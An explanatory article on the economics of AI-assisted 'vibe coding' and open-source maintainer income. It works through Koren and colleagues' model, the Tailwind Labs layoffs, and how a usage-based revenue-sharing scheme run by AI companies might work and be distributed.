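# Proposals for paying open-source maintainers after the 2026 paper "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

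## The paper and how open-source maintainers are paid

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use, change and share under a public licence, usually free of charge. Its maintainers keep a project working by fixing faults, reviewing changes and publishing releases. Since users usually pay nothing for the code, maintainers have to be rewarded in other ways, often through users' attention. In January 2026 the economists Koren, Békés and two colleagues argued in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that AI is cutting off that attention, and that open source cannot keep its present scale without major changes in how maintainers are paid. Proposals to replace the income would draw it from AI companies, voluntary funds, compulsory contributions or the projects' own sales. Some commentators deny that open source needs replacement income.

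### Packages, dependencies and registries

Programmers usually install packages, units of reusable open-source code that each do a common job, and write only the code specific to their product. A package that a program needs is called a dependency of that program. Packages have their own dependencies, so the total grows quickly. The Financial Times app depends on more than 2,000 packages, according to Learner in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, a July 2026 article in the newspaper's magazine. One of them is axios, a tool that fetches data, and axios depends on Babel, a tool that translates code. For a programmer who installs axios, axios is a direct dependency and Babel is an indirect one. The programmer may never have heard of Babel.

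Some of the most widely used packages depend on very few people. Devices use cURL, first released in 1996, to request data from one another over the internet, and its maintainers estimate that its main component has more than 20 billion installations. Over 3,000 people have contributed to it, but its creator, the Swedish developer Daniel Stenberg, told Learner that he has long been the only person working on it full time and that the volunteers come and go. The work never ends because devices, browsers and operating systems keep changing, and the code has to change with them.

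Most open-source projects live on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Users report faults there as "issues" and offer changes as "pull requests", which a maintainer reviews before merging. Finished packages go to a registry, a public download service such as npm (for JavaScript) or Maven Central (for Java). Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* counts 9.8 trillion downloads from four large registries in 2025. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, attributes most of the traffic to sprawling indirect dependencies, abandoned packages and wasteful automated tools. A download is therefore poor evidence that a person has looked at a project, and it does not by itself earn the maintainer any money.

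### How maintainers gain from their work

Many of the rewards begin with engagement, which means human users dealing directly with a project by reading its documentation, reporting a fault or asking a question. The most common reward is reputation, which can lead to a job. Before he became a journalist, Learner released a free tool that traced the downstream paths of rivers. It became very popular a few months before his interview at the Financial Times, and he draws "a straight line" from that success to his job there. Programmers also list contributions to well-known projects on their CVs. Koren told Learner that little money may be involved, "but every developer wants their package to be popular".

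Other maintainers use the attention their packages attract to sell services or products. A company that struggles with a package may find its author through the project's website and hire them as a consultant. Or the maintainer may keep the package free and sell something alongside it, such as ready-made designs, a course or a version with extra features.

Some maintainers are also paid through sponsorships, grants or wages, though many receive nothing. GitHub Sponsors lets users and companies pay maintainers directly, and foundations give grants to projects that many others depend on. Some companies employ maintainers. Rich Harris wrote Svelte, a framework for building websites, while he worked at The New York Times, and the cloud company Vercel has employed him and supported his work on Svelte since 2021. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that estimated organizations' contributions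 to open source at $7.7 billion a year, with employees' working time as the largest component.

Some of these rewards depend more on engagement than others. A maintainer can keep receiving a salary or grant whether a person or a machine installs the package. But maintainers can sell consulting and add-ons only if people come across the offer, and they can build a reputation only if people know whose work they are using.

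### The argument in words

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. As *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) recounts, he meant a way of working in which the developer accepts every change that the AI makes without reading it and pastes error messages back without comment. He recommended it only for throwaway prototypes. Koren and colleagues use the term more broadly, for software that a coding agent builds by choosing and assembling open-source packages while its user has little contact with the projects behind them. (A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code by itself.)

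"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" makes its argument with an economic model adapted from the study of international trade. In trade models, firms make goods of different quality and compete for customers. Here, developers take the place of firms. A developer learns how good a project is only after building it. Releasing it as open source takes further effort, so the developer does so only if the reward from its likely users covers that effort. The reward can be money, reputation or job opportunities. Developers build new packages from existing ones, so each good release makes the next project easier to build. The paper gives this feedback loop as one reason open source grew so fast.

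AI has two effects in the model. First, it reduces the human effort needed to build software, because an agent can find packages and fit them together. If nothing else changed, more developers would start projects, and the average quality of released packages would rise. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" treats this as the short run, when developers already build with AI but users still visit the projects themselves.

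In the long run, users also go through AI. They still benefit from the package, but they no longer read its documentation, see what its maintainer sells, or report the bugs they run into. If a maintainer's reward depends entirely on direct users, it falls in proportion to their share, so when 70% of users have moved to AI, the reward per user is 70% lower.

The loss of engagement outweighs the cost saving because the saving applies to only part of the work. The paper gives existing software a weight of one third in producing new software, with human labour making up the rest. AI makes the software share more productive, which trims the total cost, but the loss of engagement reduces everything the developer hoped to earn. Fewer developers then start projects, so fewer packages come out. Each new project costs more to build because there is less to build on, which discourages still more developers.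 Users end up worse off too, even though AI has made each package easier to use.

That last step assumes that users switch more readily between the two ways of using a package than from one package to another. Koren and colleagues think this is plausible because both ways give access to the same code and because programmers took up AI tools quickly. If the assumption were false, the gain in convenience could make up for the reduced supply of packages. The researchers have no direct estimate of how easily users swap one open-source package for another, so they borrow a figure from a study of video games.

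The model also implies that there was too little open source before AI arrived, so any decline would worsen an existing shortage. Developers weigh only their own reward when they decide whether to start a project, and that reward is a small part of what users gain. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" calculates that users receive roughly a thousand times the value developers spend building the software.

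The title "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" is blunter than the paper's result, which holds for one way of paying maintainers. The authors do not want to slow AI adoption, because they consider its benefits too large to give up. They want users who arrive through AI to bring in money too. In their example, where 70% of users go through AI and maintainers have no other income, those users would need to bring in at least 84% of what direct users do.

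### Tailwind CSS

The best-known case came from Tailwind Labs, in the same month as the paper. The company maintains Tailwind CSS, a free framework for styling web pages, and has earned most of its money by selling website templates and components for a one-time payment. According to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*, developers with a question used to search Google, land on Tailwind's documentation, notice the paid products there and perhaps buy one. AI assistants now answer the question in the developer's code editor, so the developer never visits the documentation.

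PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* reports that the company behind Tailwind laid off three of its four engineers on 6 January 2026. Its chief executive, Adam Wathan, explained the layoffs the next day in a GitHub comment, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced. Wathan was replying to a volunteer who had offered to publish Tailwind's documentation in a form that AI systems could read more easily. He wrote that Tailwind was growing faster than ever, but that traffic to the documentation was "down about 40% from early 2023" and revenue was "down close to 80%". He also wrote that people found out about the paid products only through the documentation. He thought the change would be good for users but turned it down because he expected it to reduce visits further.

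In his comment, he said when traffic began to fall but not when revenue did. In an interview on the podcast Startups for the Rest of Us, *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, he said revenue peaked at the beginning of 2023, so the two figures probably cover the same three years. If so, revenue fell much further than traffic, and revenue per documentation visit dropped to about a third of its earlier level, so the loss of visitors cannot fully explain the loss of revenue.

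In another interview, Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan described two losses. He said that fewer people discover the templates because they no longer read the documentation, and that people who would once have bought a template now ask an AI to produce the design. Only the first loss comes from the mechanism in the economists' model. The second comes from competition with a new product, and it would have hurt Tailwind Labs even if every user had kept reading the documentation.

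Tailwind's revenue also fell for reasons other than AI. A business that sells each customer one product once needs a steady stream of new customers, and Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us that nearly every web developer has now heard of Tailwind. Free competitors had also appeared. He called AI a big part of the story but doubted that it was all of it. Revenue began to fall two years before Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding", so any early effect of AI must have come mainly from chatbots that answered questions and drafted designs, and much less from agents that choose packages by themselves.

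Revenue fell by about $15,000 a month, slowly enough that Wathan missed the decline. Each month he assumed revenue had stopped falling. When he finally made a forecast over the Christmas holidays, it showed that expenses would exceed revenue in about six months. Tailwind Labs had employed eight people at its largest. After the layoffs, The Decoder reported, three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained. New sponsors signed up after the news came out, but the case had already become the standard example of the economists' argument that a package can gain users year after year while the income that pays for its upkeep falls.

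### Two ways of sorting the remedies

Koren and colleagues close with three policy directions. AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers based on how much the companies' agents use each package, much as Spotify pays artists. Foundations, companies and governments could fund projects directly. Projects could also look for income that does not depend on engagement, for example by selling licences to large companies.

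In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Whitacre (2026) groups ways of funding open source by what leads someone to pay. Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry when he wrote the essay, names three "levers". Commercialization means selling something, as Tailwind Labs does. Social validation means companies and individuals give because others will think well of them. His examples are the Open Source Pledge, whose member companies promise yearly payments to maintainers, and the Open Source Endowment, a fund built from donations. He is involved in both. Taxation means public money, as in Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. His categories only partly match the economists'. Their direct transfers include both corporate gifts and government grants, which Whitacre separates. He classes their Spotify-like scheme as the kind of social validation "that would feel most like taxation".

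## How much lost income must be replaced, according to the model

The 84% figure comes from a theorem about new projects. Koren and colleagues calculated how far the reward for writing open-source software can fall before fewer developers start projects. The reward can fall somewhat because AI makes projects easier to build. In the paper's example, where 70% of users access the software through AI, it can fall by about 11%.

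### Rewards, costs and entry

In the model, a developer earns a reward π (pi) for each user of a package. This reward combines money, reputation and job prospects into one measure, so "income" here means all three. Better packages attract more users, but the total number of users is fixed, and every new package takes some from the others.

Developers start projects as long as the expected reward covers the cost of building. As more developers join, each can expect fewer users, until the expected reward only just covers that cost and developers make no profit on average. Economists call this free entry. The number of developers who start projects at that point is m, or "entry". With the values Koren and colleagues chose, half of all rewards covers building software and the other half covers releasing and maintaining it.

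AI affects both the reward and the cost. The adoption share v is the fraction of users who reach a package through an AI and not directly. Koren and colleagues infer how useful AI is from how many people choose it:

u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ)

Here u is the productivity gain, the factor by which AI multiplies what the average user gets out of a package. θ (theta) measures how readily users switch between using a package directly and using it through AI. The less readily they switch, the larger the advantage AI must offer to reach 70% adoption. With 70% adoption (v = 0.7) and θ = 3, u is 1.49, a gain of 49%.

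Developers get the same gain when they build on other people's packages, but existing software is only one of the inputs to new software. Its weight in production is β (beta). With β = 1/3, the 49% gain lowers the cost of a project by about 12%.

### The minimum-income theorem

Putting the reward and the cost together gives a formula for entry, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

m^(1 − β/γ) ∝ π^(1 + β/σ − β/γ) · u^β

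σ (sigma) measures how readily users switch from one package to another. γ (gamma) describes how rare outstanding projects are. The fraction of projects with a quality above x is x^(−γ), so with γ = 3 only one project in eight is more than twice as good as the worst.

With the paper's values, a 1% fall in income per user reduces entry by about 1.25%, while a 1% rise in productivity raises it by less than 0.4%. Productivity therefore has to rise by about 3.3% to offset each 1% of lost income.

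The theorem gives the lowest income per user that keeps entry at its old level, π₀ being the income per user before AI. It follows from the entry formula when u is replaced by (1 − v)^(−1/θ) and m is not allowed to fall:

π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

The larger ω (omega) is, the more lost income the gain from AI can offset. With β = 1/3, σ = 1.5 and γ = 3, the denominator is 3 + 0.67 − 0.33, or 3.33. With θ = 3, ω is 0.1. At 70% adoption the right-hand side is 0.3^0.1, or about 0.89, so income per user can fall by about 11%. This is slightly less than the 12% cost saving because lower income also reduces the number of released packages to build on, which raises the cost of building again.

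At this level of adoption, maintainers who earn only from direct users lose 70% of their income per user, more than six times the theorem's limit.

### From 11% to 84%

To see who would have to make up the difference, Koren and colleagues divide income into two parts. A share α (alpha) does not depend on how users reach the software, as with a grant or a salary. The rest does. Direct users contribute their full part of it, but users who come through AI contribute less, and the missing fraction is the vibe discount ρ (rho). Adding up the contributions gives:

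π/π₀ = α + (1 − α)[(1 − v) + (1 − ρ)v] = 1 − (1 − α)ρv

The last term, (1 − α)ρv, is the loss. It must not exceed 11% when v is 0.7, so (1 − α)ρ must not exceed about 0.16.

Suppose a maintainer earned $100,000 before AI, all of it dependent on direct use. For entry to stay at its old level, such maintainers must earn about $88,700. The 30% of users who still come directly bring in $30,000, so the other 70% must bring in $58,700. That replaces 84% of the $70,000 they would have brought in as direct users.

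If AI-mediated users bring in nothing, ρ is 1 and α must be at least 0.84. The percentage is the same because α and 1 − ρ are interchangeable in the formula. In the example, $83,800 would have to come from grants, salaries or similar sources, and direct users would supply the remaining $4,900. The $83,800 is about 84% of the maintainer's old income and about 95% of the lower income the maintainer now receives.

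Most real cases lie between these extremes. If half of the old income is independent of usage, (1 − α)ρ stays within the limit as long as ρ is at most 0.32, so AI-mediated users need to contribute about 68% of what direct users do. If 70% is independent, they need to contribute about 46%.

The required payment therefore depends heavily on α, which Koren and colleagues never measure. They judge that company and foundation funding falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source, but do not estimate the actual share. It would be hard to calculate from a maintainer's accounts because the model counts reputation as income. The share also varies between projects. A maintainer on a company's payroll may have an α close to 1, while Tailwind Labs, which relied on template sales, had one close to 0. A uniform payment set for the average project would give the salaried maintainer more than the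 theorem requires and Tailwind Labs less.

### New projects, released packages and users

The theorem guarantees only the number of projects that developers start, not the number of packages they release, which in the model is proportional to income per user. When software is easier to build, developers start more projects, but these compete for the same users, so a smaller fraction is released. If income per user falls by 11%, the number of released packages also falls by 11%, even if developers start as many projects as before. The number of packages would stay the same only if AI-mediated users contributed as much as direct users do.

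Users can do well with much less. Koren and colleagues do not calculate the income that would leave users exactly as well off as before AI, but it follows from their formulas. They measure users' welfare by multiplying average quality, the productivity gain u and the number of released packages raised to the power 1/σ. Substituting the entry formula into this product leaves welfare dependent on a single changing quantity, π^(1/σ) · u. Welfare does not fall as long as that quantity does not fall, which requires:

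π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^(σ/θ)

With the same values as before, the right-hand side is 0.3^0.5, or about 0.55, so if all income depends on usage, AI-mediated users need to contribute only about 35% as much as direct users. Entry and the number of released packages would both fall by about 45%, and average quality would stay the same, but AI would make each package 49% more useful to users.

Koren and colleagues come close to this result in their conclusion, where they note that average quality declines once ρ exceeds σ/θ, or 0.5 with their values. That limit applies when few users have moved to AI. At 70% adoption, the discount can reach 0.65 before quality or welfare falls.

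The table shows what the paper's formulas imply for different contributions by AI-mediated users, assuming 70% adoption and no income that is independent of usage. All changes are relative to the time before AI. The paper does not include these figures.

| Contribution, compared with direct users | Income per user | Projects started | Packages released | Users' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −70% | −74% | −70% | −36% |
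| 35% | −45% | −45% | −45% | unchanged |
| 84% | −11% | unchanged | −11% | +44% |
| 100% | unchanged | +16% | unchanged | +57% |

At 84%, users are far better off than before AI. A payment meant only to keep AI from leaving users worse off can therefore be much lower than one meant to keep open source at its present scale. Users break even at 35%, but their welfare keeps rising with maintainers' income, so they would still benefit from higher payments.

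### How the figures change with the assumptions

Koren and colleagues use both 3 and 4 for θ and regard 2/3 as a plausible upper limit for β. The next table, also calculated from the paper's formulas, changes one assumption at a time and shows how much AI-mediated users would then have to contribute.

| Assumption changed | To keep entry | To keep users' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 35% |
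| θ = 4 | 88% | 48% |
| β = 2/3 | 72% | 35% |
| v = 0.9 | 77% | 24% |
| σ = 1 | 85% | 53% |
| σ = 2 | 83% | 21% |

A higher θ raises both figures. If users switch easily, 70% adoption is evidence of a productivity gain of only 35%, which offsets less lost income. A higher β lowers the contribution needed to maintain entry, because the gain then applies to more of the work.

In the model, users move to AI only because it has become more useful to them, and the required contribution per AI-mediated user falls as adoption rises. Adoption of 90% implies that u has risen from 1.49 to 2.15, which cuts the cost of a project by about 23% and lets developers bear a larger loss of income. The total to be collected still grows, because fewer direct users are left to pay. AI-mediated users must supply about 69% of maintainers' old income at 90% adoption, compared with 59% at 70% adoption. If people moved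 to AI for some other reason, such as their employers insisting on it, u would stay at 1.49 and 90% adoption would require a contribution of about 87% per AI-mediated user.

The 70% in the main example is illustrative. To show how fast adoption is rising, Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that the share of Python functions written by AI rose from near zero to 29% within two years, and a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude writes "70, 80, 90 percent" of the company's code. Both figures are shares of code, whereas v is a share of users, and a programmer can let an AI write most of a program and still read a package's documentation.

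The values of θ and σ are also weakly supported. Koren and colleagues base θ on observed adoption and on field experiments in which AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by 26% to 56%, which together imply a value of about 2.8. They base σ on Clements and Ohashi's 2005 study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles. They treat its estimate of 1.5 as an upper limit because they expect open-source packages to be harder to substitute for one another than games are. The value of γ depends on the same study, because data on GitHub stars show only that γ is about twice σ. Setting σ to 1.5 therefore gives γ = 3.

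The 84% stays between 83% and 85% as the borrowed σ goes from 1 to 2, even if γ changes with it, but users' welfare depends heavily on σ. If packages are harder to substitute than games, losing them hurts users more, and the 35% is too low.

These values come from the January version of the paper. The Centre for Economic Policy Research issued the paper as a discussion paper in February with the same abstract. In July, Learner described experiments by the researchers that are not in the January version. The researchers tested six coding models and found that the packages the models often recommended gained many downloads without a matching rise in engagement. This supports the assumption that ρ is high when maintainers depend on engagement, but it does not help measure θ, σ or α.

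### How much work AI saves

The assumption that could most change the 84% figure is that AI does not affect the cost of the human labour that goes into a project. In the model, AI helps developers only by making existing packages easier to use, but coding agents also write new code that people used to write themselves. If AI cut labour costs by a quarter, then under the paper's entry formula, AI-mediated users would have to contribute about 64% of what direct users do. If it cut them by half, the figure would be about 41%.

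Evidence from companies suggests that the saving is smaller than the agents' speed implies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding assistants and agents at different times. Both made coding more productive, but software output did not rise by as much. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In open-source projects, maintainers do much of this reviewing.

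Data on new packages point to a larger saving. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted new packages on four registries and tried to filter out short-lived ones. For example, they counted a project on PyPI, the Python registry, only if it had a second release within 90 days. The trend turned upwards on all four registries after February 2025, when coding agents arrived. Before filtering, yearly growth rose from 1% to 23% on PyPI and from 19% to 123% on crates.io, the Rust registry. They caution that spam, changes in registry rules and a changing population of developers may also have contributed.

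This surge is the opposite of the long-run decline that Koren and colleagues predict. It better fits their prediction for the short run, before users stop visiting the projects. Even then, the model predicts only about 16% more projects at 70% adoption and no increase in released packages. The surge could mean that AI saves more labour than the model assumes. It could also be mostly packages that hardly anyone uses, which would fit the paper's prediction of more low-quality projects that never reach users. Malo and colleagues, who cite the model, conclude that researchers should measure whether projects remain in use and maintained, not only count new ones.

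The model holds the cost of releasing and maintaining a package fixed, but that cost may also have risen. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Tunc, 2026) found that an AI code reviewer on GitHub added to maintainers' work. If the cost rose by 10%, income per user would have to rise by 10% to keep the same number of released packages.

### New users and the cost of the payments

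The model fixes the number of users, so it leaves out people who start using packages only because AI has made it easy. These new users could keep a developer's total income up while income per user fell. But if AI-mediated users paid nothing and made up 70% of the total, the number of users would have to almost triple to keep entry at its old level, which means the number of direct users could fall by only 11%. Tailwind gained users while visits to its documentation fell by about 40%, so this kind of growth did not protect it.

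The model also leaves out who pays. Raising π brings in more developers, but no user, AI company or taxpayer has less money as a result. The welfare gains in the first table therefore don't account for the cost of the payments. Subtracting that cost would probably change the gains little, because the paper estimates that users receive roughly a thousand times what developers spend.

The effect on adoption could be larger. If AI companies recovered the cost by raising subscription prices, some users would go back to using packages directly. Maintainers would regain some engagement, but users and developers would lose part of the productivity gain. If the money came from AI companies' profits or general taxation, users would not have this reason to switch back.

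## AI companies share subscription revenue by package usage

The first remedy that Koren and colleagues list is for each AI company to set aside part of its subscription revenue and divide it among maintainers according to how often its coding agents load each package. The economists call this "Spotify for open source", after the music service, which pools part of its subscribers' fees and pays rights holders by their share of all listening. Koren and colleagues describe the proposal in one paragraph and do not specify what percentage the companies should pay, which packages would qualify or who would run the scheme.

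### The case for paying by usage

AI companies sell a service that relies on open source and diverts visitors from maintainers, but they keep the whole fee. Revenue sharing would give maintainers part of it.

Payments would also grow as more people use packages through AI, because subscription revenue would rise and maintainers would receive a fixed percentage of it. Maintainers would not need to make a new appeal for donations each year. The code would stay free, so users would not need a new licence.

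Usage-based payment also fits the economists' model, in which a developer's reward is proportional to the number of users. Paying developers for each use would restore the old incentive to write packages that many people need, and no committee would have to choose the recipients. Koren and colleagues expect these payments to push the vibe discount ρ, the share of a direct user's contribution that is lost when the user switches to AI, towards zero. Whether they do depends on their size. If AI companies paid a tenth of what direct users once brought in, ρ would still be 0.9.

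In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Practical AI, Koren explained why small sums per user can matter. An open-source project earns so little from each user that it needs millions of them, whereas a company that sells software can live on a few rich clients. Koren did not discuss revenue sharing, but by the same logic, a few cents per user could support a package that millions of people use through AI.

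AI companies already record the tokens (small pieces of text) that their models process, the tools that agents call and the packages that agents download. Koren and colleagues argue that collecting audited data on packages would cost little compared with running the models and would barely affect users' privacy. They think the scheme depends more on agreement among AI companies than on new technology.

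### From subscription to payment

The company first has to decide how much revenue to share. Suppose it has 1 million subscribers who pay $20 a month. Its yearly revenue is $240 million, and 1% of that is $2.4 million. Many programmers pay more than $20. Rich Harris, the creator of Svelte, says in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* that paying $100 or $200 a month to develop software has become normal. The table shows the yearly pool from 1 million subscribers at different prices and percentages.

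| Monthly price | 1% shared | 5% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.4 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| $100 | $12 million | $60 million | $120 million |
| $200 | $24 million | $120 million | $240 million |

The smallest of these pools, at $2.4 million, could support only about 40 maintainers who each used to earn $100,000 a year from direct users. In the paper's main example, each would need about $58,700 from AI-mediated users for developers to keep starting as many projects as before. At that rate, AI companies would have to supply about $587 million for every $1 billion that maintainers used to earn from direct users. That would take roughly 245 million subscribers if the companies contributed 1% of a $20 monthly subscription, or about 2.4 million if they contributed 10% of a $200 monthly subscription.

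The company must also decide which revenue to share. A general AI subscription covers emails and essays as well as code, so taking a percentage of the whole fee would charge many people who never build software. App-building services such as Lovable charge their own subscribers and buy access to other companies' models. The same app would be charged twice if both the service and the model company shared revenue, and maintainers would get nothing if each left it to the other.

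Next, the company records which packages its agents load. The basic record can be simple, as in an experiment Koren described on Practical AI. His team described what 100 popular websites do, without mentioning technology. They asked seven AI models to build the sites and told them only to install packages through npm. Once a model had installed its packages, the researchers stopped it and listed them. An AI company could keep the same kind of list for every project its agents build, but turning these lists into a fair count of usage is harder.

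Who gets paid depends heavily on whether the company counts indirect dependencies. If it counts only direct ones, a project that uses axios generates money for the maintainers of axios but not for those of follow-redirects, a package that axios needs to run. If it counts both, the maintainers of follow-redirects also get a share, but the payment for each project may be split among hundreds or thousands of packages.

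The company then divides the pool. If R is its subscription revenue, s the percentage it shares, nᵢ the recorded uses of package i and N the recorded uses of all packages, the package receives:

payment = s · R · nᵢ / N

A package with 0.1% of all recorded uses would get $2,400 from the $2.4 million pool.

Dividing a fixed pool gives an AI company no extra reason to avoid packages, because it owes the same amount whatever its agents install. If it were charged a fee for each use, it could save money by having its agents write code from scratch instead. Koren told the host of Practical AI that agents might one day need only a few core packages. Even with a fixed pool, the company could steer its agents towards packages it owns to get some of its money back, which is one reason to have outsiders audit the usage data.

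It is hard to work out whom to pay for each package. npm lets a package list a web address for funding, but many packages have several maintainers or none. Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, cites a 2023 Sonatype survey in which only 11% of 1.2 million open-source projects had active maintainers. Seldo, who spent five years at npm, describes whole businesses that depend on tiny packages with "one maintainer, or less than one". If payments followed usage alone, some of the money would go to people who stopped working on their packages years ago, and some to large companies that already pay their own maintainers. The scheme could require recent work on a package, but someone would have to check that work, and the maintainer of a finished package that rarely needs changes might lose income.

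An AI company that sent maintainers abroad many small payments would be charged a fee on each one, so it would probably hold a maintainer's money until the balance reached some minimum. The AI companies could share one payment service, which would let a maintainer register once and receive one combined payment.

### How unequal the payments would be

Hackaday, a technology news site, objected in February 2026 that the comparison with Spotify is "painfully apt". It reported, without naming a source, that about 80% of the artists on Spotify earn almost nothing because people rarely play their tracks. It expected the same of packages, because language models choose those most common in their training data.

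The paper's own data allow a rough test of this objection. Koren and colleagues ranked GitHub repositories by their stars, which users give to projects they like, and fitted a Pareto law to the results, the same kind of formula that the model uses for the quality of projects. The lower its exponent a, the more the leading projects dominate. If usage follows the same law, the most-used fraction p of packages receives this share of the pool:

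share = p^(1 − 1/a)

The paper estimates an exponent of 1.08 for all starred repositories, which would give the top 1% of packages about 71% of the money. It estimates 2.07 for the most popular 5% of repositories. The model uses 2 for all released packages, which would give the top 1% only 10%. The paper does not calculate these shares. The 71% figure is somewhat too high for any real scheme because the formula assumes an unlimited number of packages. With the 10.32 million repositories that have at least one star, the top 1% would receive about 59%.

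The higher exponent among top projects is a sign of weaker concentration. With a higher exponent, the number of stars falls more slowly from one rank to the next, so the leading projects are closer together. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" wrongly describes it in a note as a sign of stronger concentration.

According to the paper's data, 392,828 projects have at least one other project that depends on them. The next table, also not in the paper, shows what individual packages would receive if the $2.4 million went to those projects.

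| Package's rank by usage | Equal shares | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $6 | $1,900 | $108,000 |
| 100th | $6 | $190 | $1,500 |
| 1,000th | $6 | $61 | $180 |
| Middle of the list | $6 | $4.30 | $1.40 |

Hackaday is right that most projects would receive almost nothing, but the main reason is that the pool is small. Even an equal split would give each project about $6 a year.

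A pool of $240 million would multiply every payment by 100. The package in the middle of the list would get $430 with an exponent of 2 and about $140 with the lower exponent. Neither sum would pay for much work. But about 280 packages would receive at least $58,700 with the lower exponent, compared with 10 with an exponent of 2. When there is too little money to support every project, unequal payments therefore let more projects support a maintainer.

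Nobody has published figures on how agents' use is spread across packages, so the right exponent is unknown. Stars measure attention from people rather than use by agents. The available evidence suggests that use is at least as unequal as attention. Koren and colleagues count 840,419 JavaScript repositories published as npm packages, but fewer than half that number of projects ever appear as a dependency. In the website experiment, nearly all the models recommended Tailwind. They disagreed more about what to use for a calendar, a map or a chat box, so less common packages can still be chosen.

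Maintainers' pay would also depend on which packages the models recommend. Koren told Practical AI that when a model recommended a package for one more of the 100 websites, the package's downloads rose by three to five million a week, or about 3% to 5% for a typical package. Under revenue sharing, an AI company could therefore change maintainers' incomes by releasing a new model, even if programmers' opinions of the packages stayed the same.

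### Whether unequal payments would defeat the purpose

In the economists' model, developers consider only the average reward, so they are not deterred if a few projects earn most of the money. Earnings also have a minimum in the model, because developers do not release packages that would fail to cover their costs. With the paper's parameter values, the least popular released package earns half the average.

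Real maintainers may be less willing to work for a small chance of a large reward. Koren told The Register, in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper*, that high-quality projects "can still thrive", but that promising new ones would find it harder to get started. He also feared that maintainers of "marginally successful projects" would lose their motivation. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* raises the same concern about who will produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects give up. A new project has few users, so usage-based payments would give it very little when it most needed help. A grant could support it before it had any users.

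However, some obscure maintainers could do well. Koren told The Register that the "random person in Nebraska" might give up, a reference to a cartoon in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on a small project that this person maintains without thanks. Such packages have many indirect users but few visitors, so their maintainers never earned much from engagement. They could earn more than they did before AI if the scheme counted indirect dependencies, but they might get nothing if it counted only direct ones.

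The payments would also partly reflect how unequally open-source work is shared. Seldo cites a Linux Foundation study of the fifty most popular packages, which found that 136 people had written more than 80% of the code. He also cites Harvard research attributing 96% of open source's value to 5% of developers. If a few people do most of the valuable work, they can reasonably receive most of the money. But usage is a poor guide to effort, because a tiny package that never changes can be used as much as a large one that needs daily attention.

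### Caps, minimums and separate division

Capping what any one package can receive may add very little to the payments for other packages. Suppose the $2.4 million pool has the very unequal distribution in the last column of the table, and the scheme limits each package to $10,000 a year. Thirteen packages would otherwise exceed the limit, and capping them would free about $243,000. Dividing that evenly among the other packages would give each one 62 cents more. The same money could instead pay about $10,000 each to 24 projects, but someone would have to choose them carefully.

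A guaranteed minimum of $100 a year for each of the 392,828 packages would cost more than $39 million, about 16 times the pool. It would also reward people for publishing packages that hardly anyone needs, which AI has made much easier to do.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid no recording royalties for tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. It gives that money to more popular tracks. A similar rule for packages would avoid many tiny payments. If the scheme paid nothing to packages that would receive less than $10, it would exclude about 94% of them in the very unequal case. Those packages would otherwise have received less than $2 each on average. Together, they would have received about 30% of the pool, so redistributing their share would raise payments to the remaining packages by more than 40%. The rule would not help the small projects that Koren worries about.

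Streaming services can also divide each subscriber's fee separately, as SoundCloud began to do for independent artists in 2021. Suppose two subscribers to an AI service each contribute $2.40 a year. The first subscriber's agents load package A 99 times, and the second's load package B once. If the AI company pools the money, A receives $4.75 and B receives 5 cents. If it divides each contribution separately, each package receives $2.40.

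Dividing each subscriber's money separately would help packages whose users build little software, such as those for an unusual hobby or a small scientific field. It would also make cheating less profitable. Someone who constantly ran an agent to install their own package could direct only their own $2.40 to it, whereas with pooled money they could take a share of everyone else's contributions. But separate division would do less to spread money across packages than the example suggests. If agents install the same popular packages for nearly every subscriber, those packages will receive most of the money under either method.

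The most important difference between music and open source is that music rights holders have more bargaining power. Spotify needs their permission to play a recording, and they can refuse. Open-source maintainers have already let everyone use their code for free and cannot withdraw a released version, so an AI company can keep using it whether or not it pays. Even with their stronger legal position, many musicians are unhappy with what they receive. Whitacre cites this as an objection to the proposal ("artists don't love Spotify"), though he also links to Spotify's reply.

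### Agreement among rivals

An AI company that paid alone would bear the whole cost while its rivals shared the benefit. If there were four AI companies of equal size, and each dollar paid to maintainers improved packages by $2 for the four combined, a company that paid a dollar alone would get back 50 cents. If all four paid a dollar, each would get back $2. All four would gain from an agreement, but each would gain more if only the other three paid.

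Sharing revenue could cost a single company little. One percent of a $20 monthly subscription is 20 cents, and few customers would switch to a rival over that. The company might even attract programmers who want maintainers to be paid. But 10% of a $200 monthly subscription is $20, and rivals that didn't share revenue could charge less. A company can therefore afford to act alone mainly when the payments are too small to replace much of maintainers' lost income.

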